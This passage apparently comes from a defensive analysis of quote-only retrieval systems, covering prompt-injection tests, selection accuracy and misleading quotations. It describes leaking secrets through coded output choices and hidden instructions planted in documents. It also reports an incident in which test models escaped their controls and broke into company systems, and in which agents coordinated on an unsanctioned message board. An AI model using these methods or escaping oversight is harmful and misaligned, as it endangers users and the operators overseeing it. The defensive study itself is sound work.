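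A user could also recover a secret by combining the answers to many questions, whatever the passages say. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues point out that the user could agree on a code with the model, in which the choice of one permitted output over another stands for part of the secret. Two permitted outputs are enough in principle. If the model chose one of 10,000 sentences for each answer, 250 answers could carry as much information as 200 freely chosen tokens.

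Anyone else would see only odd selections from a leaflet, so premise 2 would still be true. The attack works only if the model knows the secret and follows the code accurately. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues thought that GPT-4 would struggle with this, but expected later models to succeed. The best protection is to keep secrets out of the model's input if the user has no right to see them. Limiting the number of questions also helps, as does flagging users who ask hundreds of questions and get irrelevant answers.

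### Highlight & Summarize

Cherubin and Paverd, who work at Microsoft, built a system with several parts of the quote-only design and tested it against attacks. They assume that the documents are trustworthy and the users may not be. The system, Highlight & Summarize, divides the work between two models:

1. A retrieval program finds documents that match the user's question.
2. The highlighter reads the question and the documents, and selects passages.
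3. A program checks that each passage is an exact, unbroken and sufficiently long extract.
4. The summarizer receives only these passages. It guesses what the question might have been and writes an answer.
5. The user sees the answer, but not the guess.

The summarizer does not receive the user's words, so the user cannot give it instructions directly. In two versions, the highlighter first drafts a private answer as a form of reasoning, which improves its selections. But the summarizer writes the displayed answer in its own words, so the system is not quote-only and can misstate a passage.

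Cherubin and Paverd tested the models with 1,028 prompts that had succeeded in an earlier prompt-injection contest. They gave the models a simulated tool for sending email and counted how often a prompt triggered it.

| System | Triggered the tool | Triggered it with valid details |
|---|---|---|
| Standard RAG | 81% | 53% |
| Highlighter alone | 93% | 63% |
| Highlight & Summarize | 0% | 0% |

None of the 1,028 attempts succeeded, but the true success rate for attacks of this kind could still be as high as about 0.3%. These prompts were also written for other systems. Cherubin and Paverd rely mainly on the minimum length and a mathematical bound for attacks designed against their own system.

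The bound limits how many answers an attacker can obtain reliably. If "reliably" means at least half the time, each input to the summarizer can produce at most two such answers. A page of 500 tokens has 125,250 spans, so an attacker who can choose only one span from that page controls at most 250,500 answers. A quote-only system that displays the span itself allows at most half as many, because its renderer adds no randomness. With either system, a program can search every permitted passage in advance for text that might cause trouble, but it couldn't search everything a user might type. The bound doesn't measure how many of those answers are harmful.

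The highlighter's 93% is the most important number for a quote-only system because the system's selector does the same job as the highlighter. A renderer would have rejected the email command, which was not in the documents. But a prompt that makes the highlighter issue a command can probably also make it pick S1 and omit S2, although the experiment did not measure this.

The protection did not make the answers noticeably less accurate. Other models judged the answers of one version, Two Steps, correct for 95% of RepliQA's answerable questions, against 94% for standard RAG. On biomedical questions, Two Steps scored 89% and standard RAG 86%. When a judge compared answers directly, standard RAG did about as well as Two Steps on RepliQA and clearly better on the biomedical questions. Two Steps also took nearly nine seconds per question, compared with less than one for standard RAG.

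Two Steps declined only 1% of the RepliQA questions that had no answer in the document (about a tenth of all the questions), compared with 24% for standard RAG. The summarizer cannot correct a failure to decline, because it doesn't receive the user's question. A small highlighter that Cherubin and Paverd had trained on similar questions declined 99% of the unanswerable ones, though it found far fewer of the answers that did exist.

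The researchers also compared the highlighted passages with the finished answers, which is close to comparing a quote-only display with a written one. On the biomedical questions, a judge model preferred the finished answer in 67% of cases and the passages in 2%. But the researchers had cut both to 40 words, which can remove relevant text from the end of a quotation.

Because the summarizer doesn't receive the question, it cannot answer "yes" or "no". Cherubin and Paverd suggest that the highlighter could pass on a yes-or-no tag. They think a single bit is unlikely to create a new risk, but that seems too optimistic. If a user asks whether the company will refund her in full, a "yes" tag from a manipulated highlighter would be enough to promise her the refund.

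### Choosing from a list of actions

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a stricter design, the action-selector pattern. The model translates a request into one of a fixed set of actions, such as sending a customer the link to her last order or showing her the password settings. An ordinary program carries out the action, and the model never sees the result. It works like a telephone helpline's menu, except that customers can say what they want in their own words.

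A quote-only system also lets the model choose only from a list, with passages in place of actions. The designs differ in what the model reads before it chooses:

| Component | Reads the question | Reads the documents | Produces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | Yes | No | An action from a fixed list |
| Highlighter | Yes | Yes | Passages for the summarizer |
| Summarizer | No | Only the highlighted passages | The displayed answer |
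| Quote-only selector | Yes | Yes | Passage numbers |

Because an action selector reads no documents, text inside them cannot influence it. A developer could build a quote-only system the same way. Staff would write a short description of each passage, such as "dose for adults" or "kidney disease", and the model would see only the question and the descriptions. This is easy for a leaflet, but describing every passage in a library would take too long, and the model could not check whether a passage answers the question.

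The user can still manipulate the choice of quotations in either design. One of the ten applications that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues analyse is a chatbot for medication leaflets, where even advice to ask a doctor may be illegal if the leaflet doesn't contain it. They propose using the model to find the relevant parts of the leaflet and displaying only those, which is nearly a quote-only system. They conclude that all displayed text would come from the leaflet, but that a user could get the model to leave out contraindications, the conditions under which a patient must not take the drug. They did not test this design.

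The woman with kidney disease has no reason to do this to herself, but she might copy a question from a website without noticing that it contains a hidden instruction. A developer can make it harder for the instruction to reach the selector by having one model reduce her message to a few fixed fields, such as the medicine and her condition, and showing the selector only those fields.

### Malicious text inside documents

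Cherubin and Paverd assume that the owner has inspected the whole corpus, and Beurer-Kellner and colleagues assume that regulators keep leaflets accurate, so neither analysis covers bad documents. Many organisations have less control over their documents. A hospital's corpus may contain suppliers' brochures, and a shop's may contain customers' reviews.

Such text can steer the selector. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of a job application with instructions in small or white type that tell a model to rank the candidate first or to ignore applicants from a certain company. The same trick in a brochure could cause the selector to choose the brochure's passages whenever someone asks about a competing product. The renderer would not detect a problem, because every passage shown would be genuine.

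The malicious text may also be the passage that the system quotes. If an approver overlooks the sentence "To claim a refund, send your bank details to this address", the system can display it under the name of an approved document. Users would have more reason to believe it there than in an ordinary chatbot's answer.

Approvers already need to compare the converted text with the original to catch conversion errors. This comparison also reveals white type, which is invisible on the page but appears in the converted text. Someone has to approve every later change too, because a supplier could submit a clean brochure and add an instruction in the next edition.

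A developer can limit the damage from anything the approvers miss by showing the model one passage at a time and asking only whether it is relevant. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend this for reviews and job applications. A malicious passage can still cause the model to select it, but it cannot affect how the model judges the others. If the system shows at most three passages, though, three malicious ones may fill the screen. The method also requires running the model once for every passage. A further drawback, specific to quotations, is that a model shown only S1 cannot take into account that S2 restricts it.

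### Harm that never reaches the screen

Premise 4 concerns everything the system does apart from displaying an answer. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in July 2026, models in an internal cybersecurity test got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They then broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes agents that coordinated the attack over several days on an unsanctioned message board. A limit on displayed text would not have prevented the harm, because the agents caused it through their actions.

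A selector only has to return a short list of passage numbers, so it does not need to run code, open web pages, send messages or write files. Withholding these tools is safer than providing them and trying to contain them, because isolation can fail, as it did with OpenAI's models. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues state the rule that once a model has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any action with harmful side effects. In a quote-only system, the user's question is itself untrusted, so the rule applies from the start.

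An answer can also cause harm through the software that receives it. If a pharmacy connects the leaflet system to a program that orders tablets when it reads S1, the model can order tablets by quoting S1. The developer then has to consider what each passage would cause the program to do, as with an action selector. A passage can also contain a web link or an image. If the renderer loads the image from an outside server, the server's owner learns that someone has just received that passage, so the renderer should show plain text.

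## How often does the system choose the right passage?

An exact quotation may still not answer the question. According to the documentation for KR Labs' *Verbatim RAG*, the software behind ACL-Verbatim, it "prevents hallucination" because everything in an answer comes from the source documents. Recski and colleagues call ACL-Verbatim "hallucination-free", but they define hallucinations as inaccurate, irrelevant or nonsensical output, and copying only rules out invented wording.

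In an example from *KR Labs at ArchEHR-QA 2025*, someone asks why surgeons performed an emergency repair on their father's aorta. The answer begins "The emergency salvage repair was performed due to:" and lists three sentences from his medical record. Two describe the rupture and the operation. The third reports that his wound is healing well, which cannot be a reason for operating. The case comes from *A Dataset for Addressing Patient's Information Needs related to Clinical Course* (Soni and Demner-Fushman, 2025), which labels the third sentence irrelevant.

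### Where the choice can go wrong

The leaflet system could fail its users in six ways:

| Error | Question | What the user sees |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval misses the document | Can I take these with kidney disease? | A passage from the leaflet of a kidney drug |
| Wrong passage | How often can I take a tablet? | S5, on how long tablets keep |
| Passage too short | How much can I take? | "one tablet", without "every six hours" |
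| Passage too long | How long do the tablets keep? | All five sentences |
| Quoting instead of abstaining | Can I drink alcohol with these? | S3, "Most users report no side effects." |
| Abstaining instead of quoting | How often can I take a tablet? | No passage |

The selector cannot choose the right passage if retrieval fails to find it. If retrieval finds the right passage for 90% of questions, and the selector then chooses it 80% of the time, users see it for only 72% of questions.

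Tests of selectors often don't measure retrieval. In Recski and colleagues' test, a model wrote the query "parsing merge predicate sequence equivalence conditions" from a 1991 paper on parsing. The retrieval program returned five chunks from four other papers. Annotators judged two of the chunks relevant, and the test scored selectors on how well they marked the evidence in those two. A selector could have gotten a perfect score without seeing the paper the query came from.

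### Precision, recall and F1

Three measures are standard for passage selection, here counted in words:

precision = correct words shown ÷ all words shown

recall = correct words shown ÷ all words that should be shown

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The right answer for the woman with kidney disease is S1 (8 words) and S2 (12 words). If the system shows S1 and S3 (6 words), 8 of its 14 words are correct, so precision is 57%. It has shown 8 of the 20 correct words, so recall is 40%, and F1 is 47%. Other answers would score as follows:

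| What the system shows | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1 alone | 100% | 40% | 57% |
| The whole leaflet | 48% | 100% | 65% |
| S2 alone | 100% | 60% | 75% |
| S1 and "do so without asking a doctor" | 100% | 70% | 82% |

The last answer is the most dangerous, because it tells her to take the tablets without asking anyone. It still has the highest score, because F1 counts a missing "not" as one missing word.

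Some tests score whole spans instead of words, and count a span as correct only if it starts and ends in the right places. Recski and colleagues argue against this with an example. Two relevant 45-character spans are separated by 10 irrelevant characters, and a system selects all 100 characters. It scores zero, although it included all the relevant text and 90% of its selection was relevant.

### How a token classifier selects text

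ACL-Verbatim's token classifier works in five steps:

1. A program joins the question and one retrieved chunk into a single input of up to 8,192 tokens.
2. The classifier gives each token of the chunk a score between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to be evidence.
3. The program keeps the tokens that reach a threshold, set at 0.2, and joins adjacent ones into spans.
4. It drops spans shorter than 10 characters and merges neighbouring spans that are at most 20 characters apart.
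5. A template displays the spans with references to their sources.

Suppose the classifier gives high scores to "People with kidney disease" and "without asking a doctor" but only 0.15 to "must not do so". The threshold alone would split S2 into two fragments and lose the prohibition, but the merging rule restores the full sentence because the gap is only 16 characters long, counting spaces. The rules can also remove a good answer. If someone asks how often to take a tablet and the classifier marks only "six hours", the program drops it because nine characters is too short.

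Recski and colleagues trained the classifier on about 21,000 query-chunk pairs in which a larger model, Qwen 3.6 35B, had marked any evidence. About half the pairs contained no evidence, so the classifier had many examples of when to select nothing.

KR Labs says that the whole pipeline can run without a large language model.

### ACL-Verbatim's results

To test selectors, Recski and colleagues took 20 queries and the five chunks that their retrieval program ranked highest for each. A model had written the queries in two stages, first as full questions and then as the short phrases people type into search engines. The annotators found 78 spans of evidence in 47 of the 100 chunks and none in the other 53. The table gives word-level scores for the classifier and some of its rivals:

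| Selector | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACL-Verbatim's classifier, 150 million parameters | 65.4 | 45.4 | 53.6 |
| GLM-5 | 44.5 | 53.8 | 48.7 |
| Mistral Small, default prompt | 40.4 | 56.0 | 46.9 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B, prompt asking for paragraphs | 39.4 | 57.4 | 46.7 |
| Mistral Small, prompt asking for paragraphs | 34.2 | 73.0 | 46.6 |
| Zilliz Semantic Highlight, a ready-made highlighter | 47.0 | 22.1 | 30.1 |

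The classifier had the highest F1, ahead of Qwen, the model that had labelled its training data. But about a third of the words it selected were not evidence, and it missed more than half of the evidence words. It selected 28 of the 78 evidence spans in full.

The classifier's advantage came from precision, and much of that precision came from abstaining. It selected nothing in 60 of the 100 chunks, compared with 35 for Mistral Small with the paragraph prompt. Since 53 chunks were irrelevant, Mistral must have quoted from at least 18 of them, and the classifier must have passed over at least 7 relevant ones. One query was for the number of downsampled training examples in hate speech detection. A retrieved chunk described a hate speech dataset in detail but didn't mention downsampling. The classifier selected nothing from it, but four of the other selectors quoted passages on merged labels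 or the size of the dataset.

A lead of five points on 20 queries is weak evidence that the classifier is better. The five chunks for one query tend to be easy or hard together, so the test provides less information than 100 independent cases would. Recski and colleagues also chose the threshold of 0.2 because it gave the best F1 on these same 100 chunks. With a threshold of 0.5, the classifier's F1 was 49.3, barely above GLM-5's.

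The researchers annotated the chunks themselves, and people who build a system may unintentionally favour it when they decide what counts as correct. The researchers did not measure how often annotators agreed. They admit that only an expert in parsing could reliably judge the chunks for the query about merge predicates. They marked a single sentence (2% of the text) in one of those chunks and 76% of the text in another, but someone else might have drawn the boundaries differently.

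The result may not hold for other documents either. A version of the classifier trained on several kinds of text scored 46.3 on the same test, below GLM-5. The language models had no special training for the task.

### Tests on patient records

ArchEHR-QA is a contest for systems that answer questions about hospital records. *Overview of the ArchEHR-QA 2025 Shared Task on Grounded Question Answering* (Soni, Gayen and Demner-Fushman, 2025) describes the first edition, which had 20 development cases and 100 test cases. Each case has a patient's question, a clinician's shorter version of it and an excerpt from a record with numbered sentences. Annotators labelled each sentence essential, supplementary or not relevant. The main measure of selection, strict F1, is calculated on whole sentences, and only essential ones count as correct.

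KR Labs entered an early version of VerbatimRAG that classified sentences, not tokens. It tried two selectors: Google's Gemma 3 27B, which was given instructions but no training for the task, and a small medical classifier trained on 58,000 sentences from records that Gemma had generated. On the development cases, Gemma had 56% precision and 73% recall, and the classifier had 46% precision and 91% recall. Unlike ACL-Verbatim's small classifier, which selected too little, this 2025 classifier selected too much. KR Labs had counted supplementary sentences as relevant when training it, which may have led it to select more.

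In the test, the Gemma version scored 42.01% overall and the classifier version 41.85%. The overall score is the average of strict F1 and the similarity of the written answer to a reference text. The entry gave mixed answers, and Gemma also rewrote any that exceeded the contest's 75-word limit.

KR Labs reported that its system far outperformed the organisers' baseline, Llama 3.3 70B with simple instructions. The organisers then revised their labels, and most of the lead disappeared:

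| Strict F1 | First labels | Revised labels |
|---|---|---|
| KR Labs, Gemma version | 52.1 | 45.2 |
| Baseline | 33.6 | 43.7 |

When reviewers changed a label, they most often changed it from essential to supplementary. That would hurt a system that selects many sentences and help one that selects few, which fits both results. Soni and Demner-Fushman also tested a program that is close to a quote-only system without reasoning. It ranks sentences by how close their meaning is to the question and shows the top ones up to the word limit. It scored 46.2 on the same cases, slightly above KR Labs' score.

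The labels are uncertain. Clinicians who reviewed the first labels kept about 77% of them, and the next reviewer kept about five in six of the revised labels. In both rounds, reviewers could see the existing labels, so people working independently would probably have agreed less.

### Stronger models in 2026

The 2026 edition of ArchEHR-QA scored sentence selection as a separate task, with 47 test cases. *Neural at ArchEHR-QA 2026* (Majeedi, Gajjala and colleagues, 2026) describes the system that came first, with a strict F1 of 63.7. The system used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 with instructions that a program had tuned on the development cases. It ran the model five times on each case and kept the sentences chosen in at least three runs.

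About 60% of the sentences the winning system selected were essential, 18% were supplementary and 22% were irrelevant. The system missed about a third of the essential sentences. Records in the full dataset have 6.6 essential sentences on average, so a typical answer would lack about two of them.

The third-placed system tested more of the quote-only design than the others described here. Arvan, Haeri and colleagues (2026), in *UIC-AIHealth4All at ArchEHR-QA 2026*, used GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which reason before they reply. The model first drafted answers that cited sentence numbers. It then reread the record alongside the drafts and classified each sentence, which it labelled essential only if the drafts would lack support without it. Both steps enforced an output format. Only the sentence numbers counted in the selection task, so the drafts served as private reasoning. A sentence was selected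 if at least four of seven versions of the system voted for it.

This system scored 62.9, with 59% precision and 67% recall. The vote beat the best single version by 3.2 points. That version had found 82% of the essential sentences in the 20 development cases, so results on a few familiar cases predicted test performance poorly.

Soni and Demner-Fushman's earlier experiment suggests that drafting an answer first helps. Compared with writing the answer and its references together, drafting first raised strict F1 by 1.8 to 5.3 points for all three of their models.

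The top six teams scored between 60.9 and 63.7, and with only 47 cases, differences this small could be due to chance. The older GPT-4.1 did at least as well as GPT-5.2, though models released since then may do better. Hospitals that cannot send records to an outside company may be able to use an open model. *BIT.UA-AAUBS at ArchEHR-QA 2026* (Jonker, Christiansen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the open model MedGemma 3 27B was highly competitive with the right prompt. Their team came tenth in sentence selection.

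All these tests are easier than searching a full record. The organisers matched each question with a record that could help answer it, then removed most of the irrelevant paragraphs, leaving excerpts that average 26 sentences. The contest therefore doesn't measure retrieval or abstention.

Longer documents cause more errors. In *LLMs as Assessors*, Saha, Mitra and Dutta (2026) asked language models to extract the relevant parts of Wikipedia articles and compared the results with passages people had highlighted. The models had particular trouble when only a small part of a long article was relevant, or when the relevant parts were far apart. If S2 were ten pages after S1, a selector might well miss it. Some models accepted too many articles as relevant, while larger and newer ones rejected too many.

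### When to abstain

A classifier's threshold determines how readily it abstains. Raising ACL-Verbatim's threshold from 0.2 to 0.5 increased precision from 65% to 70% and reduced recall from 45% to 38%. Which setting is better depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Let p be the chance that a passage is relevant, w the harm of showing an irrelevant passage and m the harm of leaving out a relevant one. Showing the passage does less expected harm than leaving it out when:

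p > w ÷ (w + m)

A threshold of 0.2 is right if leaving out a relevant passage is four times as harmful as showing an irrelevant one. This assumes that the scores are accurate probabilities, which a developer would have to check. F1 does not measure harm, so the threshold with the best F1 may not be the safest.

A higher threshold isn't always more cautious. Suppose a selector gives S1 a score of 0.9 for the woman's question, S2 0.6, S4 0.3, S3 0.1 and S5 0.02:

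| Threshold | Passages shown |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | S1, S2, S4 |
| 0.5 | S1, S2 |
| 0.7 | S1 |
| 0.95 | None |

If the threshold is raised from 0.5 to 0.7, the system shows the dose without the warning. A developer can reduce this risk by using two thresholds. The system would answer only if at least one passage scored 0.7 or higher, and would then show every passage that scored 0.2 or higher.

Abstaining also gets harder as the system searches more text. If none of five retrieved chunks answers the question, the selector has to reject all five. If it has a 95% chance of rejecting each one and its errors are independent, it rejects them all 77% of the time and shows the user an irrelevant quotation the other 23%. Cherubin and Paverd's results suggest a similar trade-off, since their trained highlighter declined nearly all unanswerable questions but missed many answers that existed.

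A language model that returns passage numbers may not provide scores, but a developer can run it several times and count the votes for each passage. Arvan and colleagues did this in a related task, matching the sentences of a clinician's answer to sentences in the record. When they required three votes out of five instead of four, recall rose by 4.2 points and precision fell by 2.4.

Models also decline to select a passage for reasons unrelated to relevance. In eight cases with sensitive clinical content, Arvan and colleagues' model returned a refusal instead of a selection, and correction prompts did not fix the problem. A quote-only system should report such a refusal as a failure, not as an abstention.

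## How can an exact quotation still mislead?

Even when no one intends to deceive, a system can choose a relevant passage, copy it exactly and still leave the reader with a false belief. A sentence's meaning may depend on the sentences around it, the question above it, and when and where its author wrote it.

### What the leaflet loses in extracts

When the woman with kidney disease sees only S1, "Adults may take one tablet every six hours", she can't tell from the wording that an exception follows.

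If she sees only S2, she will probably interpret "do so" from her own question, which is still on the screen. That gives roughly the right meaning if she asked "Can I take these tablets?" But if she asked "Can I stop taking these tablets?", then "People with kidney disease must not do so without asking a doctor" seems to mean that she should keep taking them.

A false assumption in the question can also make an exact quotation misleading. If someone asks "Since these are safe in pregnancy, how often can I take them?", S1 answers the second half and seems to confirm the first, although the leaflet does not mention pregnancy. Google had a similar problem with the extracts it shows above its search results. According to TechRadar's *Google has a new way of protecting you from misinformation in Search*, the company decided not to show them for questions with a false premise, such as one asking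 when Snoopy assassinated Abraham Lincoln.

S3, "Most users report no side effects", is just as true without S4, but someone who asks about dangers and sees only S3 will probably feel reassured. The word "most" allows for exceptions, but the reader can't tell from it that one of them is a severe rash.

Readers can also mistake quotations from different documents for a single passage. Suppose the corpus includes a leaflet for a stronger medicine, which adults may take once a day, and the system shows "Swallow the stronger tablets whole" from that leaflet, followed by S1. A reader who thinks both sentences are about the stronger medicine could take four times the permitted dose. Keeping each leaflet's sentences in their original order does not prevent this, because the two sentences come from different leaflets.

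### Five types of error

*Extractive is not Faithful* (Zhang, Wan and Bansal, 2022) counts errors like these in summaries made entirely of sentences, or parts of sentences, copied from news articles. Sixteen systems each summarised 100 articles, giving 1,600 summaries. Most of the examples in the table come from summaries of one article, which reports that most climbers fail to reach the top of Mount Everest, that they leave their trash behind, and that an Indian army team plans to collect it.

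| Type | Definition | Example | Share of summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect coreference | A word such as "they" or "that" refers to something different in the summary than in the article | With the trash left out, "That's why" the army is climbing seems to refer to the climbers' failures | 3.9% |
| Incomplete coreference | Such a word refers to nothing, or could refer to several things | The summary opens with "That's why" | 15.4% |
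| Incorrect discourse | A linking word or part of a sentence connects to the wrong text | "More than 200 climbers have died" runs on into "to clean up the trash" | 1.1% |
| Incomplete discourse | A linking word or part of a sentence lacks the text it should connect to | The summary opens with "But they do leave their trash" | 10.7% |
| Other misleading information | The selection gives a wrong impression in some other way | Footballers and wrestlers seem to have won a steak-eating contest | 4.9% |

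At least one of these errors appeared in 484 summaries (30.3%). Many of the errors puzzle the reader rather than misinform them. The two "incorrect" types, which create a claim that isn't in the article, affected at most about 5% of summaries. Zhang, Wan and Bansal cite earlier studies of news summaries that models wrote in their own words, in which about 30% and 42% were unfaithful. Copying therefore seems safer, although the studies did not count quite the same errors.

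Quoting S2 alone is an incomplete coreference. Quoting S1 alone, or S3 without S4, is an error of the type in the last row. People also find it hardest to agree on errors of this type. Two annotators read each summary, and the 4.9% counts only the 79 summaries that both called misleading, not the other 70 that only one of them did.

The system with the fewest errors copied the first three sentences of each article. The two systems with the most errors chose text for its overlap with a human-written summary, so they often took sentences from the middle of the article that relied on earlier ones. Choosing better content can therefore make the loss of context worse, and a score such as F1 would not measure that loss.

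All sixteen systems are older than today's large language models, and none of them answered questions. A model that reads the whole leaflet first could notice that "do so" needs S1, but newer models than those sixteen still make such errors. In *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum* (Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin, 2024), GPT-4 answered questions mostly in quotations. Its answer about the hierarchy of the Episcopal Church opens with "In contrast, the Episcopal Church puts an emphasis on shared authority", and the reader never learns what the contrast is with. This is an incomplete discourse by Zhang, Wan and Bansal's definitions. However, GPT-4 is now an old model, and one example doesn't show how often such errors occur.

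### True of another year, place or name

A newer experiment measures one kind of context error, in which a true passage concerns a different case from the one in the question. In *MisleadQA*, Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026) gave six open-weight models 959 multiple-choice questions, with "Insufficient information" as an option. Some questions asked for a US state's minimum wage on a certain date. The model might read a true statement of the wage in another year, or a false statement that the other year's wage applied on the date in question. Both statements pointed to the same wrong answer.

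The table shows how often the models chose that wrong answer. It covers only questions they got right without any text. The second column also leaves out the few they got wrong when given only the correct passage.

| Passage | Alone | Together with the correct passage |
|---|---|---|
| True, but about another time, place or entity | 29.3% | 0.9% |
| False | 75.4% | 21.0% |

True passages misled one model, OLMo-2-13B, 73% of the time, and the other five 21% of the time on average. The models had between 8 and 32 billion parameters and did not reason before answering, so stronger models may do better. They also answered questions rather than selecting quotations, so the figures don't show how often a selector would display such a passage.

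The 0.9% figure is still useful to someone preparing a corpus. A passage about the wrong year does little harm if the model also receives the one about the right year, so the danger is greatest when the corpus does not cover the user's case or retrieval misses the passage that does. A correct passage offers less protection against a false one. The models chose the wrong answer 38.1% of the time when the false passage came first and 3.9% of the time when the correct one did.

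### When the source itself is the problem

Sometimes the passage has all its context and the document is at fault, or the reader takes it for something it is not:

- **A false statement.** The manufacturer meant "eight hours" and printed "six".
- **Superseded advice.** A hospital guideline is still the latest edition, but a separate safety notice has since overruled one of its paragraphs.
- **A view the author rejects.** A pharmacist's article says "Doubling the first dose brings faster relief" and explains in the next paragraph why this is wrong.
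- **Irony, advertising or fiction.** A magazine column jokingly recommends the tablets for bad marriages.
- **A rule for another country.** "Pharmacists may sell these tablets without a prescription" is true only where the author lives.

GopherCite, a DeepMind system that backs each claim with a quotation, has given misleading answers supported by real quotations. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, it answered "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan. When asked what firemen do to houses that contain controversial books, it answered "burn them" and quoted a summary of the novel *Fahrenheit 451*. Menick and colleagues report that human raters judged both answers reasonable and supported by their quotations.

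In both cases the false claim was in the model's own words. A quote-only system would have shown the sentence with "slogan" in it, giving the reader a fair chance of not being misled. The sentence from the summary of the novel is harder to recognise as fiction without the document's title above it.

Cutting a sentence short can turn a rejected view into an assertion. Another of GopherCite's quotations came from an article that debunks the myth that people use only a tenth of their brains. The article contains the words "we needed only 10 percent of our brain", but they come after the word "if". Allowing only whole sentences prevents this cut, but it does not help with the pharmacist's article, where the rejected view is a complete sentence.

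### What GopherCite's raters measured

The 2022 evaluation of GopherCite is an early example of people judging quotations as evidence. Paid raters read a question, the model's claim and the quotation, then judged whether the answer was "plausible", meaning a reasonable reply in a conversation, and whether it was "supported", meaning the quotation alone was enough to convince them that the whole answer was true.

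| Questions | Number | Plausible and supported | When attempting about 70% of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searches that people had typed into Google | 115 | 80% | over 90% |
| Requests for explanations, from Reddit | 121 | 67% | over 80% |

The percentages in the third column have margins of error of six or seven points. Answers and passages that people had chosen scored 83.5% on the Google questions. GopherCite's own scores come from generating up to 64 answers per question and having a second model, trained on earlier ratings, pick the best. The last column shows the results when the system declined to answer the questions whose best answers the second model scored lowest.

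These scores hardly measure whether a quotation leaves out important context. Raters had instructions to judge relevance from the quotation and the document's title, and the second model also saw the quotation without the rest of the document. In the medicine leaflet example, S1 would have counted as good support for "Yes, adults can take one every six hours", because neither the raters nor the second model would have seen S2.

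Menick and colleagues also tested GopherCite on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to draw out false answers. Raters found 59.3% of its answers plausible and supported, but only 22.2% truthful and informative. Without any sources, the underlying model, Gopher, gave truthful and informative answers 21.2% of the time. Quoting reduced the share of truthful answers from 31.0% to 22.4%, but made the answers more informative.

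Exact quotations can mislead partly because there may be no passage that states the true answer. Few web pages explain that Red Bull does not make people grow wings, but many repeat the slogan. An approved corpus can leave out advertisements and novels, but Menick and colleagues doubt that a list of trusted sources is enough, because even good sources contain errors and no list covers every subject. A quote-only system can abstain when its corpus lacks an answer, but it would still display the manufacturer's "six hours".

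### Showing the neighbouring sentences

An easy way to restore context is to show the sentence on each side of the chosen one. With the leaflet, this would give:

| Chosen | Shown | What is still wrong |
|---|---|---|
| S1 | S1, S2 | Nothing |
| S2 | S1, S2, S3 | S3 appears without the warning about the rash |
| S3 | S2, S3, S4 | S2 appears without S1, so "do so" has no clear meaning |
| S4 | S3, S4, S5 | Nothing |
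| S5 | S4, S5 | "A few" appears without "Most users" |

The method repairs S1, the most dangerous case, but in three of the five rows it adds a sentence that is out of context. Showing whole paragraphs avoids many of these problems if the exception is in the same paragraph as the rule, but real leaflets often put doses and warnings in separate sections.

The selector can read more than the system displays. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) describes Claimify, a program that breaks answers into separate claims for checking. For each sentence, Claimify gives its model a set number of the sentences before and after it, and can add the headings above it. A renderer could also display those headings with each passage. Many sentences under the heading "If you have kidney disease" would be safer to quote if the heading appeared with them.

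### Linking exceptions to rules

People preparing the corpus can record which passages must appear together. In the leaflet, they would link S1 with S2, and S3 with S4. The renderer adds every passage linked to the model's selection, then every passage linked to those, until there are none left to add. If the model selects only S1, the woman sees both S1 and S2.

This works even if the model misses the exception or someone has manipulated the model. The links also reduce the leaflet's 32 possible answers to eight, so a pharmacist has fewer to check. Any limit on the number of passages must apply only to those the model selects, not to those the renderer adds, or the renderer might cut off the warning.

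Finding the links takes work. A model could suggest them, but a person would have to approve them, and each new document may contain exceptions to old ones. The hospital's safety notice won't protect anyone until someone links it to the paragraph it overrules. Long chains of links are a problem in law, where a clause may be "subject to" a section that has its own exceptions. The renderer could end up displaying much of an act.

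### Labels for date and scope

A fixed label on each passage, giving the medicine, country and date, would show the reader that S1 is not from the leaflet for the stronger tablets. Labels such as "Advertisement" or "The author rejects this view" could warn readers about other misleading passages, although leaving those passages out of the corpus is simpler.

Labels may help the selector less than expected. In a separate test on 200 questions, Wang and colleagues asked their models whether each passage applied to the case in the question. The true passages about another case all stated which time, place or entity they described, yet the models classified only 62.4% of them as not applicable. When a model had classified such a passage correctly and had to answer from it, it still chose the wrong answer 20.3% of the time.

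A filter is more dependable than a label when the scope is known in advance. The user picks her country and medicine from a menu, and an ordinary program withholds passages about any other country or medicine from the model. This works only for distinctions that someone has recorded. Neither a label nor a filter corrects a false statement in a current leaflet for the right country.

Telling the model to be careful also prevents some correct answers. Wang and colleagues instructed their models to answer only from text that applied to the question, and otherwise to abstain. When the models had only a true passage about another case, they chose the wrong answer 15.1% of the time instead of 29.3%, and abstained 78% of the time instead of 12%. But when they had only the correct passage, they answered correctly 91% of the time instead of 99%. For a medicine leaflet, the added caution may well be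 worth losing some correct answers, since a user who sees no passage can still ask a pharmacist.

### Passages that make sense alone

A manufacturer writing a new leaflet could replace S2 with "People with kidney disease must not take these tablets without asking a doctor." The system could then quote this sentence without S1.

Removing words like "do so" is not enough. S1 is dangerous because it already makes sense on its own. Its author would have to include the exception in the sentence, for example "Adults without kidney disease may take one tablet every six hours." A medicine with ten exceptions would need a very long sentence or a pointer to a list. An organisation can make such changes only to documents it writes itself, so this approach does not help with statutes or published research.

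### A second model that checks the context

Before the renderer displays anything, a second model could read the question, the selected passages and the full document, and decide whether something is missing. This model should be able to return only a verdict or the ID numbers of passages to add, so that the display still contains only quotations.

Checkers that test whether the source supports each sentence are little use here, because a copied sentence always has that support. Zhang, Wan and Bansal tried five existing automatic measures. The best correlated at 0.37 with the number of error types people had found in a summary, and none of the others exceeded 0.17. *Detecting Contextomized Quotes in News Headlines by Contrastive Learning* (Song, Song and colleagues, 2023) describes a detector for misleading headline quotations, which looks for quotations that don't match the meaning of anything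 in the article. It would have a similar problem, because a quote-only system's passages always have a match.

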